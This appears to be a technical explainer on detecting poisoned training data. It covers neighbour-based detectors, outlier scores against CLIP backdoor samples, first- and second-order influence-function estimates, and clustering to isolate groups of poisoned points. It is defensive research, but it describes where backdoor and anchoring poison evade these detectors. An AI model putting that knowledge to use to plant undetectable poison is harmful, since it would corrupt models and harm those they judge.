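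A third defence, Neighborhood Class Comparison, finds the majority label among a point's nearest neighbours, then doubles the number of neighbours and finds the majority again. It flags the point if the two majorities differ. This can catch poisoned points that outnumber their clean neighbours at close range, because the wider neighbourhood may still have a clean majority. The defence caught at least 98% of the poisoned points on both datasets, but its precision was only 55% on MNIST and 62% on CIFAR-10. Gulciftci and Gursoy attribute the false alarms mainly to clean points near the boundary between the classes.

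The last defence ignores labels and flags points that are unusually close to their neighbours, whereas outlier detection usually flags points that are unusually far away. It uses the nearest 10% of the dataset as each point's neighbourhood. It also achieved perfect scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

These results come from favourable conditions. Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy, which a defender could not do without knowing which points are poisoned. The two defences based on class averages also require the defender to know which class the attacker is imitating. Gulciftci and Gursoy leave tests on other attacks to future work.

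Anchoring would be harder for these defences to detect in some respects, because the attacker adds copies with both labels, which moves both class averages, and the targets need not be near either average. Searching for points that are too close together seems more promising. In the 800-person example, the combined dataset has 880 points, so each neighbourhood would contain 88. Each copy in the larger group would have 56 neighbours at distance zero, but each copy in the smaller group would have only 24. This approach would also flag the honest targets, and on COMPAS it would probably flag many real defendants who share the same few recorded features.

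### Why local outlier scores work on CLIP

Local outlier scores can be very effective against other kinds of poison. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) used them to find backdoor samples in the training data of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. An attacker can plant a backdoor in CLIP by poisoning only 0.01% of the training set.

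The defender first trains a model on the suspect data and uses it to convert each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The defender then compares each embedding with a random batch of others. One of the scores that Huang and colleagues tested is a simplified version of LOF, which replaces the density calculation with a ratio of k-distances:

SLOF(p) = average of k-distance(p) / k-distance(o) over the k nearest neighbours o of p

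The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a poisoned sample scores higher than a clean one. With embeddings from a ResNet-50 image model, the simplified score had an AUC of at least 97% against all ten attacks, and 99.86% against the standard attack, which uses a small patch as its trigger. Results were weaker with another image model, ViT-B-16, where the AUC fell to 71% for patches in images whose captions already matched the attacker's target.

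When poison is this rare, a detector can have a high AUC but low precision. The dataset had 2.3 million image-caption pairs, so a poisoning rate of 0.01% is about 230 samples. To catch 95% of them with the simplified score, a defender would also have to flag 0.25% of the clean samples, or about 5,750. Fewer than 4% of the flagged samples would be poisoned.

That precision may be acceptable for web data, where losing some clean samples does little harm. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of samples with the highest scores on a related measure and retrained the model. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%.

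Poisoned images differ from anchoring poison mainly in their position. Images with the same trigger share a strong and unusual feature, and training places their embeddings together, far from the clean ones. The attacker does not directly choose where those embeddings go. In an anchoring attack, the detector works on the same features that the attacker sets, so the attacker can put the poison in the middle of the clean data.

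Random batches also separate the poisoned samples from one another. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 samples contains an average of only 0.2 poisoned ones, so a poisoned sample's neighbours are nearly always clean. Random batches separate even repeated images. Huang and colleagues found that similar birthday-cake pictures, all with the same caption, appear 798 times in the original dataset and act as an accidental backdoor, but a batch contains fewer than one of them on average.

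The advantage shrinks when poison is common. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a batch contains about 205 poisoned samples, and the AUC of the simplified score with k = 16 fell to 63%. Raising k to 256, more than the number of poisoned samples, restored the AUC to 99.99%. At 5%, with about 102 poisoned samples per batch, the score still worked well with k = 16. The poisoned embeddings are not exact duplicates, and their region can remain sparser than the clean data even when it contains more than k of them.

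Random batches alone would not make ordinary LOF work on anchoring, since even a single copy at 2 scored only 0.83 in the first example. They might help if each label had its own detector. In the 800-person example, 56 of the 296 people in the smaller class are copies, so a random batch of 50 from that class would contain about nine, fewer than the default of 20 neighbours. The copies could then stand out if honest members of that class were rare near the target, but neither the CLIP study nor the Beta Poisoning study tested random batches with separate detectors for each label.

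## Estimating how the model would change if a group were removed

An attacker can hide poisoned points among clean ones, but the poisoned points still have to change the model for the attack to work. A defender can measure a group's effect on the model exactly by removing the group and retraining. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s, estimate this effect without retraining.

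### The influence of one point

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the technique to modern machine learning. They start by changing the weight of one training point z by a small amount ε:

θ(ε) = the value of θ at which ℒ(θ) + ε · L(z, θ) is smallest

Each point has weight 1/n in the average loss ℒ, so ε = −1/n removes z completely. The derivation has four steps.

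1. At the new minimum, the gradient is zero:

   ∇ℒ(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

2. When ε is small, θ(ε) is close to the original parameters θ*. Let Δ = θ(ε) − θ*, and replace each gradient with its straight-line approximation around θ*:

   [∇ℒ(θ*) + ε∇L(z, θ*)] + [H + ε∇²L(z, θ*)] Δ ≈ 0

3. The term ∇ℒ(θ*) is zero because θ* minimises the average loss. The term ε∇²L(z, θ*)Δ is a product of two small quantities, so drop it too. This leaves ε∇L(z, θ*) + HΔ ≈ 0.
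4. Multiply by the inverse of the Hessian to get Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ*).

Setting ε = −1/n gives the estimated change in the parameters when the defender removes z:

Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

In the earlier example with training points 1, 2 and 6, the trained parameter was 3, the Hessian was 1, and the gradient at the point 6 was −3. If 6 is removed, the formula predicts a shift of −1, to 2, but the true new minimum is 1.5. The error comes from the term dropped in step 3, which accounts for the curvature lost with the point. Here the point supplies a third of the curvature. If it were one of 1,000 points with equal curvature, the estimated shift would be 0.1% too small.

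Koh and Liang checked the estimates with logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They picked a misclassified test image and took the 500 training points with the largest estimated influence on it, then retrained the model leaving out one of these points at a time. The predicted and actual changes in the loss matched closely. For a small neural network that had not fully converged, the correlation between them was 0.86 over the 100 most influential points.

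### The target function decides which attacks show up

By the chain rule, the resulting change in the target function f is approximately

∇f(θ*) · Δ = (1/n) ∇f(θ*) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If f measures harm, a negative value means removing z should reduce that harm.

In logistic regression the gradient at a point is (p − y)x, so a point tends to have more influence when the model fits it badly. Its influence also grows when its features lie in a direction in which the other points vary little, because those points then do little to constrain the model in that direction.

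A defender cannot use statistical parity difference directly as f, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. It is calculated from counts of favourable predictions, and a tiny change in the parameters usually flips none of them. The defender can instead use the gap between the two groups' average predicted probabilities. In logistic regression, the gradient of this smoother gap is the average of p(1 − p)x over held-out members of the advantaged group, minus the same average over the disadvantaged group. People near the decision boundary get the most weight, because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5.

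Koh and Liang had a similar problem with a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner. Influence estimates from the original loss were far too large, but estimates from a smoothed version had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

Poison can change the parameters a lot and still have almost no estimated influence if the change does not affect f. The accuracy attack that Mehrabi and colleagues tested barely changed the fairness measures, so a defender who used only the fairness gap could rank its poison low. To expose a backdoor, the defender would need a target measured on inputs that contain the trigger, which requires knowing or guessing the trigger.

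Using a narrow target, such as the loss on one example, can reveal a problem that the average loss would hide. Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission to hospital. The data originally included 24 children, three of whom were readmitted. They removed 20 of the children who were not readmitted, leaving three readmissions among four children, and the model began to misclassify many children in the test set. When they used the loss on one misclassified child as the target, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The model's weights did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the feature marking a patient as a child. The average loss over all patients would probably not have revealed it either, because children were so rare.

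Without held-out data, a defender can estimate how much the model's loss on each training point would rise if that point were removed from the training set. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails, then checked the emails in order of this self-influence, starting with the highest. They found the flipped labels faster this way than by starting with the emails with the highest training loss or by checking at random.

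Self-influence is less suitable for detecting anchoring attacks, because when one copy is removed, the others still push the model toward the same label. In the simplified calculation with 56 copies of one honest target, removing one copy lowers the probability of the copies' label only from 56/57 to 55/56, and both round to 98.2%.

### Adding up the influences of a group

The simplest estimate for a group S adds up the estimates for its members:

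Δ_add = (1/n) H⁻¹ · (sum of ∇L(z, θ*) over the points z in S)

The estimated change in f is again ∇f(θ*) · Δ_add. This additive, or first-order, estimate treats each removal as if all the other points stayed in the data.

The 56 copies show why a defender should look at groups. At p = 56/57, the gradient at each copy is −x/57, while the gradient at the honest target is 56x/57. The target's estimated influence is 56 times as large as that of any single copy and has the opposite sign, so ranking single points by the size of their influence would put the target first.

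Summing the copies' gradients improves the estimate, but not enough. The sum is −56x/57, so removing all 56 copies appears to matter only as much as removing the one honest person. Removing the copies would actually reverse the prediction for those features, while removing the honest person would hardly change the predicted probability. Other people with similar features would usually pull the probability below 98%, which would give the copies larger gradients and make the error less extreme. If the copies and their target are in the same cluster, their contributions also partly cancel.

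Part of the error arises because the additive estimate uses the Hessian of the full dataset, although only the remaining points determine the curvature after a removal. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026) describes this substitution as an approximation for when the removed share is small, but a cluster may contain a fifth of the data or more.

### The second-order estimate

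Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, derive a correction by reweighting all the points in the group together. Suppose the group contains m of the n training points, a share of α = m/n. They multiply the weight of each point in the group by 1 + ε and the weight of every other point by 1 − εm/(n − m), which keeps the total weight constant. Setting ε = −1 removes the group.

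They then write the shift in the parameters as a series in powers of ε:

θ(ε) − θ* = εθ⁽¹⁾ + ε²θ⁽²⁾ + …

Substituting this series into the zero-gradient condition and matching terms with the same power of ε gives

θ⁽¹⁾ = −Δ_add / (1 − α)

θ⁽²⁾ = [α/(1 − α)] · (I − H⁻¹H_S) θ⁽¹⁾

Here H_S is the average Hessian of the points in the group, and I is the identity matrix. The correction θ⁽²⁾ depends on how the group's curvature differs from the full dataset's.

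The main theorem adds the two terms, θ⁽¹⁾ + θ⁽²⁾, which corresponds to ε = +1, or doubling the group's weights. For removal, ε = −1, so the first term changes sign. The second does not, because (−1)² = 1:

Δ₂ = −θ⁽¹⁾ + θ⁽²⁾ = [1/(1 − α)] · [I + (α/(1 − α)) · (H⁻¹H_S − I)] Δ_add

A later formula in the same paper, for the change in loss when a group is removed, has these signs. Pradhan and colleagues print the up-weighting version, and their second term also lacks a division by n − m. On German Credit, that omission would make the correction hundreds of times too large, so their code presumably differs from the printed formula.

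A small least-squares problem shows how much the correction matters. The model predicts y as θx, with loss ½(θx − y)², so the curvature at each point is x². Eight clean points have x² = 0.75 and y = 0, so θ = 0 fits them exactly. Two poisoned points have x² = 2 and y = x, so θ = 1 fits them.

The average curvature is (8 × 0.75 + 2 × 2)/10 = 1, so the poisoned group, which is 20% of the data, has twice the average curvature. Training on all ten points gives θ* = 0.4. The gradient at each poisoned point is 2 × (0.4 − 1) = −1.2, so the additive estimate of the shift is −2.4/10 = −0.24.

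| Method | Shift in θ | Relative to additive estimate | θ after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive estimate | −0.240 | 1.00 | 0.160 |
| Additive estimate divided by 1 − α | −0.300 | 1.25 | 0.100 |
| Second-order estimate | −0.375 | 1.56 | 0.025 |
| Retraining | −0.400 | 1.67 | 0 |

The eight remaining points supply only 60% of the original curvature, so the true shift is the additive estimate divided by 0.6. Dividing by 1 − α corrects for the number of points removed but not for their higher curvature. The second-order estimate also corrects for most of the effect of that higher curvature. A defender who used the up-weighting formula and reversed the sign of the result would get −0.225, which is worse than making no correction.

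The second-order formula still underestimates the shift when a group supplies most of the curvature. If the group in this example had four times the average curvature, the true shift would be five times the additive estimate, but the second-order estimate would be only 2.19 times the additive estimate. This could easily happen in an anchoring attack, because identical copies all add curvature in the same direction.

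Basu and colleagues also assume that the loss has a small third derivative, so its curvature changes little as the parameters move. Least squares meets this assumption because its curvature is constant, but in logistic regression the curvature at a point is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.017 at p = 56/57 and 0.25 at p = 0.5. If removing the copies returned the honest target's probability to 0.5, the curvature at that point would rise more than 14-fold.

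### Tests against retraining

Basu and colleagues removed each group, retrained the model, and compared both estimates with the actual change in loss on a misclassified test point. They measured the estimates' accuracy by Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the estimates plotted against the true changes form a rising straight line.

The synthetic dataset had 10,000 points, five features and two classes. With logistic regression and randomly chosen groups, the second-order estimates stayed fairly close to the true values even when a group contained 60% of the data, while the first-order estimates were far off. For small groups, the second-order correction made little difference.

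The MNIST experiments included both random groups and coherent groups, whose members all had the same label. When more than 36% of the data was removed at random, the second-order estimate almost always improved the correlation by more than 40%. With 50% removed, the improvement exceeded 55%. For coherent groups of 100 to 3,500 images, the improvement was at least 15% at every size.

The coherent groups are more like a defender's clusters, because removing similar points tends to push the model in one direction. When groups are the same size, dividing by 1 − α multiplies every estimate by the same number, which doesn't change the correlation, so the gains must come from the curvature correction. The division matters when a defender ranks clusters of different sizes, because it raises the estimate by 5% for a cluster with 5% of the data and by 67% for one with 40%.

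Basu and colleagues tested both estimates on a neural network with two hidden layers, removing 10% to 50% of the training images. Both estimates understated the true changes and correlated poorly with them, though the second-order estimate was slightly better.

They also used the second-order estimate to search for the most influential group of a given size. When points interact, those with the largest individual influences may not form the most influential group. On 20,000 synthetic points, the search found groups with higher estimated influence than choosing points by individual influence did. However, they scored the groups with the same second-order estimate that the search was designed to maximise, and did not check the scores by retraining.

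Pradhan and colleagues tested estimates of changes in fairness, the target in the GOPHER experiment. They trained logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network on the German Credit dataset, removed groups of points, and compared the estimated and actual changes in three fairness measures, including statistical parity difference. The second-order estimate was closer to the actual change than the additive one, especially for large groups, and was most accurate when the parameters changed little.

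A third estimate takes one gradient descent step from θ* with the group removed. Because the full-data gradient is zero at θ*, this is the same as replacing H⁻¹ in the additive estimate with a fixed step size, so the estimate doesn't account for the curvature of the loss. It was less accurate than the second-order estimate.

On Adult, a larger dataset about income, the second-order estimate greatly understated the effect of removing groups from a neural network's training data. GOPHER still found groups whose removal reduced the bias. A ranking can still be accurate if the estimate understates every group's effect about equally, but the poor correlations that Basu and colleagues found suggest that a defender cannot rely on the errors being this even.

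### How much the estimates cost

Computing the Hessian and its inverse directly takes on the order of nd² + d³ operations for n training points and d parameters. This is quick for logistic regression with a few dozen features, but infeasible for a large neural network.

Koh and Liang avoid building the Hessian H by using Hessian-vector products. A program can multiply H by a list of numbers v in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. To find H⁻¹v, it can search for the list t that minimises ½t · Ht − v · t, because Ht = v at the minimum. The conjugate gradient method does this with one Hessian-vector product per round. It needs up to d rounds for an exact answer but often gets close in far fewer.

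Another method needs even less computation because it approximates the Hessian using one randomly chosen training point in each round. On the 55,000 images of digits, Koh and Liang obtained accurate estimates by averaging ten runs of 5,000 rounds each, which is fewer rounds in total than the number of images.

If the defender first computes s = H⁻¹∇f(θ*), the influence of any training point z is s · ∇L(z, θ*)/n. The defender can therefore score every point with one inverse-Hessian calculation, then score each cluster by adding up the scores of its points.

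The second-order estimate takes more computation because it also depends on each group's Hessian. Even if s is already available, the defender has to do another inverse-Hessian calculation for each cluster to get Δ_add, and then a Hessian-vector product over the cluster's points. In the MNIST experiments by Basu and colleagues, the first-order estimate averaged 16.7 seconds and the second-order estimate 28.2 seconds.

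Pradhan and colleagues computed the Hessian and all the gradients in advance. Their influence estimates for removing up to 10% of German Credit were then as much as 10,000 times faster than retraining. When they copied the dataset until it had 1.6 million rows, both estimates were still fast for a group containing 5% of the data. The one-step gradient method took about as long as retraining, partly because they started each retraining from the original model's parameters.

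The preparation can take more time than it saves if there are only a few groups. For the neural network on Adult, it took about 1,800 seconds, and GOPHER then took 56 seconds to search many possible groups. Retraining without one group took just over 10 seconds, so a defender could have retrained the model about 180 times in the same total time, leaving out a different group each time. With 10 or 20 clusters, retraining would have been faster and avoided the underestimation.

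The Hessian may have no inverse, so practitioners usually add a small positive number to each entry on its diagonal, a step called damping. *LoRIF* (2026) describes methods that replace the Hessian with simpler matrices, and identifies storing or recomputing the gradient of every training example as a separate bottleneck for large models. These gradients do not depend on the target function, so *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) aims to store them for reuse with many targets.

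These shortcuts can reduce accuracy. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) notes that methods based on Hessian-vector products lose some information and are not always accurate for larger models. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues) avoids inverting the Hessian by sampling parameter values and using statistics of the loss.

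### Caching the calculation for many groups

A defender who tries many different clusterings may have to estimate the effects of hundreds of groups. Badó and Fenech (2026), in *Clustered Influence Functions*, speed this up by first clustering the training points' gradients. For each gradient cluster c, they compute and store r_c = H⁻¹ḡ_c, where ḡ_c is the cluster's average gradient and H is a damped approximation to the Hessian. They then approximate the calculation for any group S as

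H⁻¹ · (sum of gradients in S) ≈ sum over c of n_c(S) · r_c

where n_c(S) is the number of points in S that belong to gradient cluster c. A new group then requires only counting and addition.

The approximation has two sources of error. The gradients in a cluster may differ from their average, though using more clusters can reduce this difference. The stored solutions may also be inaccurate, and more rounds of computation can improve them.

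Badó and Fenech tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 150 groups for each model. The table gives the total running times and rank correlations, presumably with estimates computed separately for each group.

| Model | Separate calculations | With the cache | Speed-up | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 32.1 hours | 2.1 hours | 15.3 times | 0.94 |
| AlexNet | 63.3 hours | 5.4 hours | 11.7 times | 0.99 |
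| ResNet-18 | 75.0 hours | 5.4 hours | 13.9 times | 0.75 |

With 50 gradient clusters, the correlation for ResNet-18 rose to 0.94.

A plain-language summary of *Clustered Influence Functions* lists detecting poisoned examples as a possible use. But the cache helps little when a defender has one target function and uses the additive estimate, because computing s once already covers every group. It becomes useful when there are many groups and many targets, or when the defender wants second-order estimates for many groups. The cache reproduces the additive shift with less computation, so it has the same errors as the additive estimate.

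### Interactions in the target function

The second-order estimate of Basu and colleagues corrects the shift in the parameters but still treats the target function as a straight line. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, do the reverse. They keep the additive shift and account for the curvature of the target:

change in f ≈ ∇f(θ*) · Δ_add + ½ Δ_add · H_f Δ_add

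where H_f is the Hessian of the target function. The second term is a sum over pairs of points in the group. If u_a = H⁻¹∇L(a, θ*) is the parameter shift associated with point a, before division by n, each pair contributes in proportion to

κ(a, b) = u_a · H_f u_b

When the target curves upward in every direction, κ is positive for two points that push the model in similar directions and negative for two that push it in opposite directions.

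For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues prove that κ(a, b) equals (p_a − y_a)(p_b − y_b) multiplied by a measure of how similar the two points' features are. Similar points therefore interact positively if they have the same label and negatively if they have opposite labels. In an anchoring attack, every pair of identical copies has the same positive interaction, so the total over these pairs grows with the square of the number of copies. Each copy interacts negatively with its honest target.

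The least-squares example shows how the two corrections work together. Let the target be the average loss on held-out points like the eight clean ones, so f(θ) = 0.375θ². Removing the two poisoned points moves θ from 0.4 to 0 and changes the target by −0.060.

| Shift used | Target treated as a straight line | Target's curvature included |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, −0.240 | −0.072 | −0.050 |
| Second-order, −0.375 | −0.113 | −0.060 |
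| True, −0.400 | −0.120 | −0.060 |

Correcting only the shift gives an estimated change in loss of −0.113, which is less accurate than the estimate with both errors left in place. The errors partly offset each other because the additive shift is too small, while the straight-line approximation overstates the benefit of each further step towards the minimum. GOPHER combines the second-order shift with a straight-line approximation of its target, a fairness gap. That gap can curve either way, so GOPHER's errors need not follow this pattern.

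Heo and colleagues tested the estimates on six combinations of dataset and model, ranging from logistic regression to ResNet-9, an image network. They chose groups of similar points, retrained without each group, and compared the groups' rankings by estimated and actual change in held-out loss. The additive estimate ranked groups well on MNIST but had almost no correlation with the actual changes in the harder cases. The interaction-aware estimate had the highest correlation in all six, with gains of up to 0.67.

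Adding the correction from Basu and colleagues to the interaction-aware estimate either made little difference or reduced the correlation substantially, although the combination was almost exact in the least-squares example. Heo and colleagues attribute the problem to non-convex losses, since the model's parameters may then not change smoothly as a group's weight changes.

The same interactions matter when choosing data to add. Heo and colleagues used influence estimates to select 13,534 examples for training the language model Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions. Across seven tasks, the model averaged 57.3 with examples chosen by the additive estimate, 63.0 with random examples and 66.9 with examples chosen by the interaction-aware estimate. The additive estimate probably did worse than random selection because it tends to select many similar examples, whose benefits overlap.

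*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) proposes another correction to the parameter shift. The method divides the group into smaller clusters, computes an additive shift for each, and weights the shifts using the removed points' curvature. In the least-squares example, with one parameter and no damping, it gives the true shift, which is 1.67 times the additive estimate. In tests on logistic regression and two neural networks, it predicted changes in loss better than the additive estimate did. However, Choi and colleagues compared the predictions with a substitute for retraining that penalises large changes from the original model, so the results do not show how closely the method would match full retraining.

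## Dividing the training data into clusters

Poisoned points reinforce one another, so a defender has to remove them together to see their full effect. This requires guessing which points belong together, which the defender can do by running a clustering algorithm on the data.

### Why single points are not enough

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, tested single-point influence estimates on a backdoor attack. They trained an image classifier on about 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, 20 of which carried the attacker's trigger, a small red square. They then estimated how removing each training image would change the average loss on 20 test inputs. Only 2 of the 20 poisoned images were among the 190 with the highest estimated influence. A random 190 images would usually contain none, so the estimates were better than chance,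 but they missed most of the poisoned images.

Lin and colleagues checked whether poor estimates were to blame by retraining the model 39 times, leaving out a different image each time. They tested the ten images with the highest estimated influence, the ten with the lowest, and all remaining poisoned images. For many poisoned images, the true effect was nearly as small as for clean ones, so even a perfect estimate of single-image influence would not have separated them from the clean images.

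In a related experiment with 50 poisoned images in the training set, Lin and colleagues could discard up to half of the data at random without weakening the attack. A random half contains about 25 of the poisoned images, which was evidently enough for the attack to work.

One alternative to clustering is to train many models on random subsets of different sizes, then use regression to work out which images matter when many others are missing. In a test with 20 poisoned images, this method had a precision of 95% and a recall of 59%, but it required training about 2,500 models. Clustering needs much less computation because the defender uses a model that is already trained to estimate the effect of removing each cluster.

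A defender who checks a cluster by retraining without it should also retrain without the same number of randomly chosen points, since removing any large set of points can change a model. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for poisoned multimodal data, includes such a control. It also measures the effect of removing a set separately from the influence of its individual members, and does not require the two to agree.

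### k-means and Gaussian mixtures

Pradhan and colleagues tried two clustering algorithms. The simpler one, k-means, divides the points into k clusters, where the user chooses k. It looks for k centres, μ₁ to μₖ, that minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre:

J = sum over all points xᵢ of the smallest ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²

The algorithm has four steps.

1. Place k starting centres, for example on k randomly chosen points.
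2. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes cluster.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can increase J, so the algorithm always stops, but it may stop at a poor solution. Course notes from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, therefore recommend running it from several starting positions and keeping the best result. The output is one cluster number for each point.

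K-means places the boundary between two neighbouring clusters halfway between their centres, so it works best when clusters are round and similar in size. According to the scikit-learn documentation, k-means handles elongated or irregular clusters poorly, and distances become inflated in very high-dimensional data. A small group of copies inside a broad clean group also violates the assumption that clusters are round and similar in size.

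A Gaussian mixture treats the data as a blend of k bell-shaped clouds:

p(x) = π₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + πₖN(x; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here πⱼ is the share of the data in cloud j, μⱼ is the cloud's centre, and Σⱼ is its covariance matrix, which describes its width and direction. Expectation-maximisation fits the model by alternating between calculating the probability that each point came from each cloud and updating each cloud's share, centre and covariance, with the points weighted by those probabilities. A defender can use the final probabilities to assign each point to its most probable cloud before adding up influences.

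scikit-learn's *Gaussian mixture models* describes the method as a generalisation of k-means that takes account of covariance. The clouds can be stretched, tilted and unequal in size, although the user still has to find the right number of them. This flexibility requires a lot of data. With 20 features, each cloud has 20 numbers for its centre and 210 for its covariance, so a mixture of five has 1,154 adjustable numbers. The earlier example had only 880 people. If the defender ignores correlations between features, the total falls to 204.

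A Gaussian mixture may isolate exact copies of a training point that k-means would leave in a broader cluster, if the fitting procedure starts close enough to that solution. A Gaussian component centred on identical points can shrink indefinitely, and its density there grows without limit. scikit-learn prevents this by adding a small constant to each variance, but a very narrow component around the copies still fits the data extremely well.

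### Features, scaling and labels

If the defender clusters only on features, a poisoned point that copies an honest point's features exactly ends up in the same cluster as that point, unless a tie between clusters is broken arbitrarily. Adding more clusters does not separate the two points, so the defender has to use the labels or some other information that differs between them.

The scale of each feature matters because the objectives of k-means and Gaussian mixtures depend on distances or variances. In k-means, if one column holds loan amounts in the thousands and another holds ages in years, the loan amounts determine the clusters almost entirely. Defenders usually standardise the features first, dividing each by its standard deviation. A Gaussian mixture with full covariance matrices can adapt to different scales, but its starting parameters may still depend on them.

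The earlier one-feature example shows how scaling interacts with labels. The clean bad risks are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the clean good risks are at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, and the attacker adds three identical points at 2, labelled as good risks. Suppose the defender adds the label as a second coordinate, with 0 for bad and w for good, and runs k-means with three clusters. The table compares two ways of dividing the data.

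| Division | Total squared distance | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies stay with the bad risks, and the honest good risks split in two | 12.5 + 1.875w² | 14.4 | 29.4 |
| Copies form their own cluster | 20 | 20 | 20 |

When w is 1, k-means reduces the total distance most by using its third centre to split the honest good risks. The copies get their own cluster in the best solution only if w is greater than 2. If the defender first standardises the feature, whose standard deviation is about 5, the threshold drops to about 0.4, so an ordinary label of 0 or 1 is enough to separate the copies.

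The label has less effect on the clustering when there are more features. With 20 standardised features, the average squared distance between two random people is about 40, but a label of 0 or 1 adds at most 1 to that distance. The defender can give the label more weight, or split the data by label and cluster each part separately. In the example, running k-means with two clusters on the good risks separates the three copies from the five honest people.

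If honest people with the same label have similar features, they will still share a cluster with the copies. Their influences are then unlikely to cancel out, because in logistic regression similar people with the same label push the parameters in similar directions.

Pradhan and colleagues name the two algorithms they used in the poisoning test but do not report the number of clusters, how they scaled the data, or whether they included the labels. Anyone repeating the test has to choose these settings, and different choices could put the same poisoned points into very different clusters.

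### What a cluster's total can hide

Even an accurate estimate of a cluster's influence can be misleading if the cluster is badly chosen. In the examples below, a point's score is the estimated reduction in harm from removing it, so points with higher scores are more suspicious.

| Cluster | Total score | Average score | Half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 poisoned points at +1 and 160 clean points at −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
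| 500 clean points at +0.05 | 25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 20 poisoned points at +1 | 20 | 1 | 0 |

The first cluster contains the most poison but has a total of zero, because the clean points cancel out the poisoned ones. If the defender divided it into its poisoned and clean parts, the totals would be +40 and −40, and the poisoned part would rank first.

Training makes this kind of cancellation likely. Because the training gradients sum to zero, the clusters' first-order scores also sum to zero. If a model is flexible enough to match the share of good risks in every region, the positive and negative gradients also nearly cancel within each small region, so clusters formed without using labels would all have totals close to zero. Logistic regression is less flexible, so the gradients cancel less and the defender has more to find.

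Retraining without a mixed cluster can also fail to reveal the poison in it. If the gradients in the cluster sum exactly to zero and the loss is strictly convex, the original parameters still minimise the loss on the remaining points. Removing the cluster therefore leaves the model unchanged, even if removing only its poisoned half would change the model a great deal.

The other two clusters show how size affects ranking. The 500 clean points have a higher total than the 20 poisoned ones, so a defender who ranks by total would inspect 500 harmless records first. Ranking by average puts the poisoned cluster first but favors tiny clusters. A cluster of one honest person with an unusual history and a score of +1.5 would outrank all 20 poisoned points.

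The last column shows how a defender could spot the mixed cluster. Choi and colleagues prove that the standard group estimate is equivalent to replacing the group's members with a single average. They use a quantity called Bregman information to measure the variation that this average hides. For one target function, their version is half the variance of the influence scores. It is 0.125 for the mixed cluster and zero for a cluster of 200 points that all have no influence, although both clusters have the same total influence.

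Choi and colleagues also tested whether estimates are less accurate for groups with more hidden variation. For each model and group size, they removed 100 random groups and compared the spread of scores with the squared error of the standard estimate, treating each of 100 test examples as a separate target. The table gives the median rank correlation.

| Model and dataset | 1% removed | 20% removed | 50% removed |
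|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Dogfish | 0.865 | 0.475 | 0.140 |
| Small neural network, MNIST | 0.701 | 0.340 | 0.121 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 0.525 | 0.190 | 0.145 |

For small groups, a wide spread is a useful sign that the estimate may be wrong. It is a much weaker sign for the groups produced by coarse clustering, since five equal clusters each contain 20% of the data. Choi and colleagues also tested random groups rather than groups of similar points, and measured the error against their penalised substitute for retraining.

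A very small part of a group can have a large effect. Choi and colleagues split random groups of 6,000 MNIST images in two by their gradients, and one group separated into parts of 5,997 and 3 images. The two parts had opposite effects on the loss for several digits. Across all the groups, predictions that used both parts had a median R² of 0.995 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.636 for predictions that used only the larger part's contribution.

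### Clustering by influence instead of features

One way to avoid mixing opposing points is to cluster them by how they affect the model. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) introduces InfEmbed, a method that does this for test examples. It turns each example's gradient into a short list of numbers, called an influence embedding, which had 100 entries in most of the paper's experiments. The dot product of a training example's embedding and a test example's embedding approximates the training example's influence on the test example. InfEmbed then runs k-means on the test embeddings, so each cluster contains test examples that depend on the training data in similar ways.

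A defender could apply the same idea to training points. In logistic regression, the similarity between the gradients of two points is

(p − y)(p′ − y′)(x · x′)

This quantity has the same form as Heo and colleagues' interaction term, so it is negative for a copy and its clean target. The two points' gradients differ by exactly x, however well the model fits either one.

The copies may still be hard to separate from everyone else. In the earlier calculation with 56 copies, each copy's gradient was −x/57, which is close to zero. Honest people whom the model classifies confidently and correctly also have gradients close to zero, so k-means could put them all in one large cluster. Scaling every gradient to the same length would remove this problem, because only the directions would matter. Wang and colleagues similarly rescaled the cluster centres after each round and found this helpful.

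The clustering step may not need the Hessian. In tests by Choi and colleagues, partitioning by plain gradients produced almost the same accuracy as partitioning that accounted for curvature, and took a median of 0.28 seconds instead of 59.4 seconds on MNIST groups. The researchers still used curvature to calculate each part's influence.

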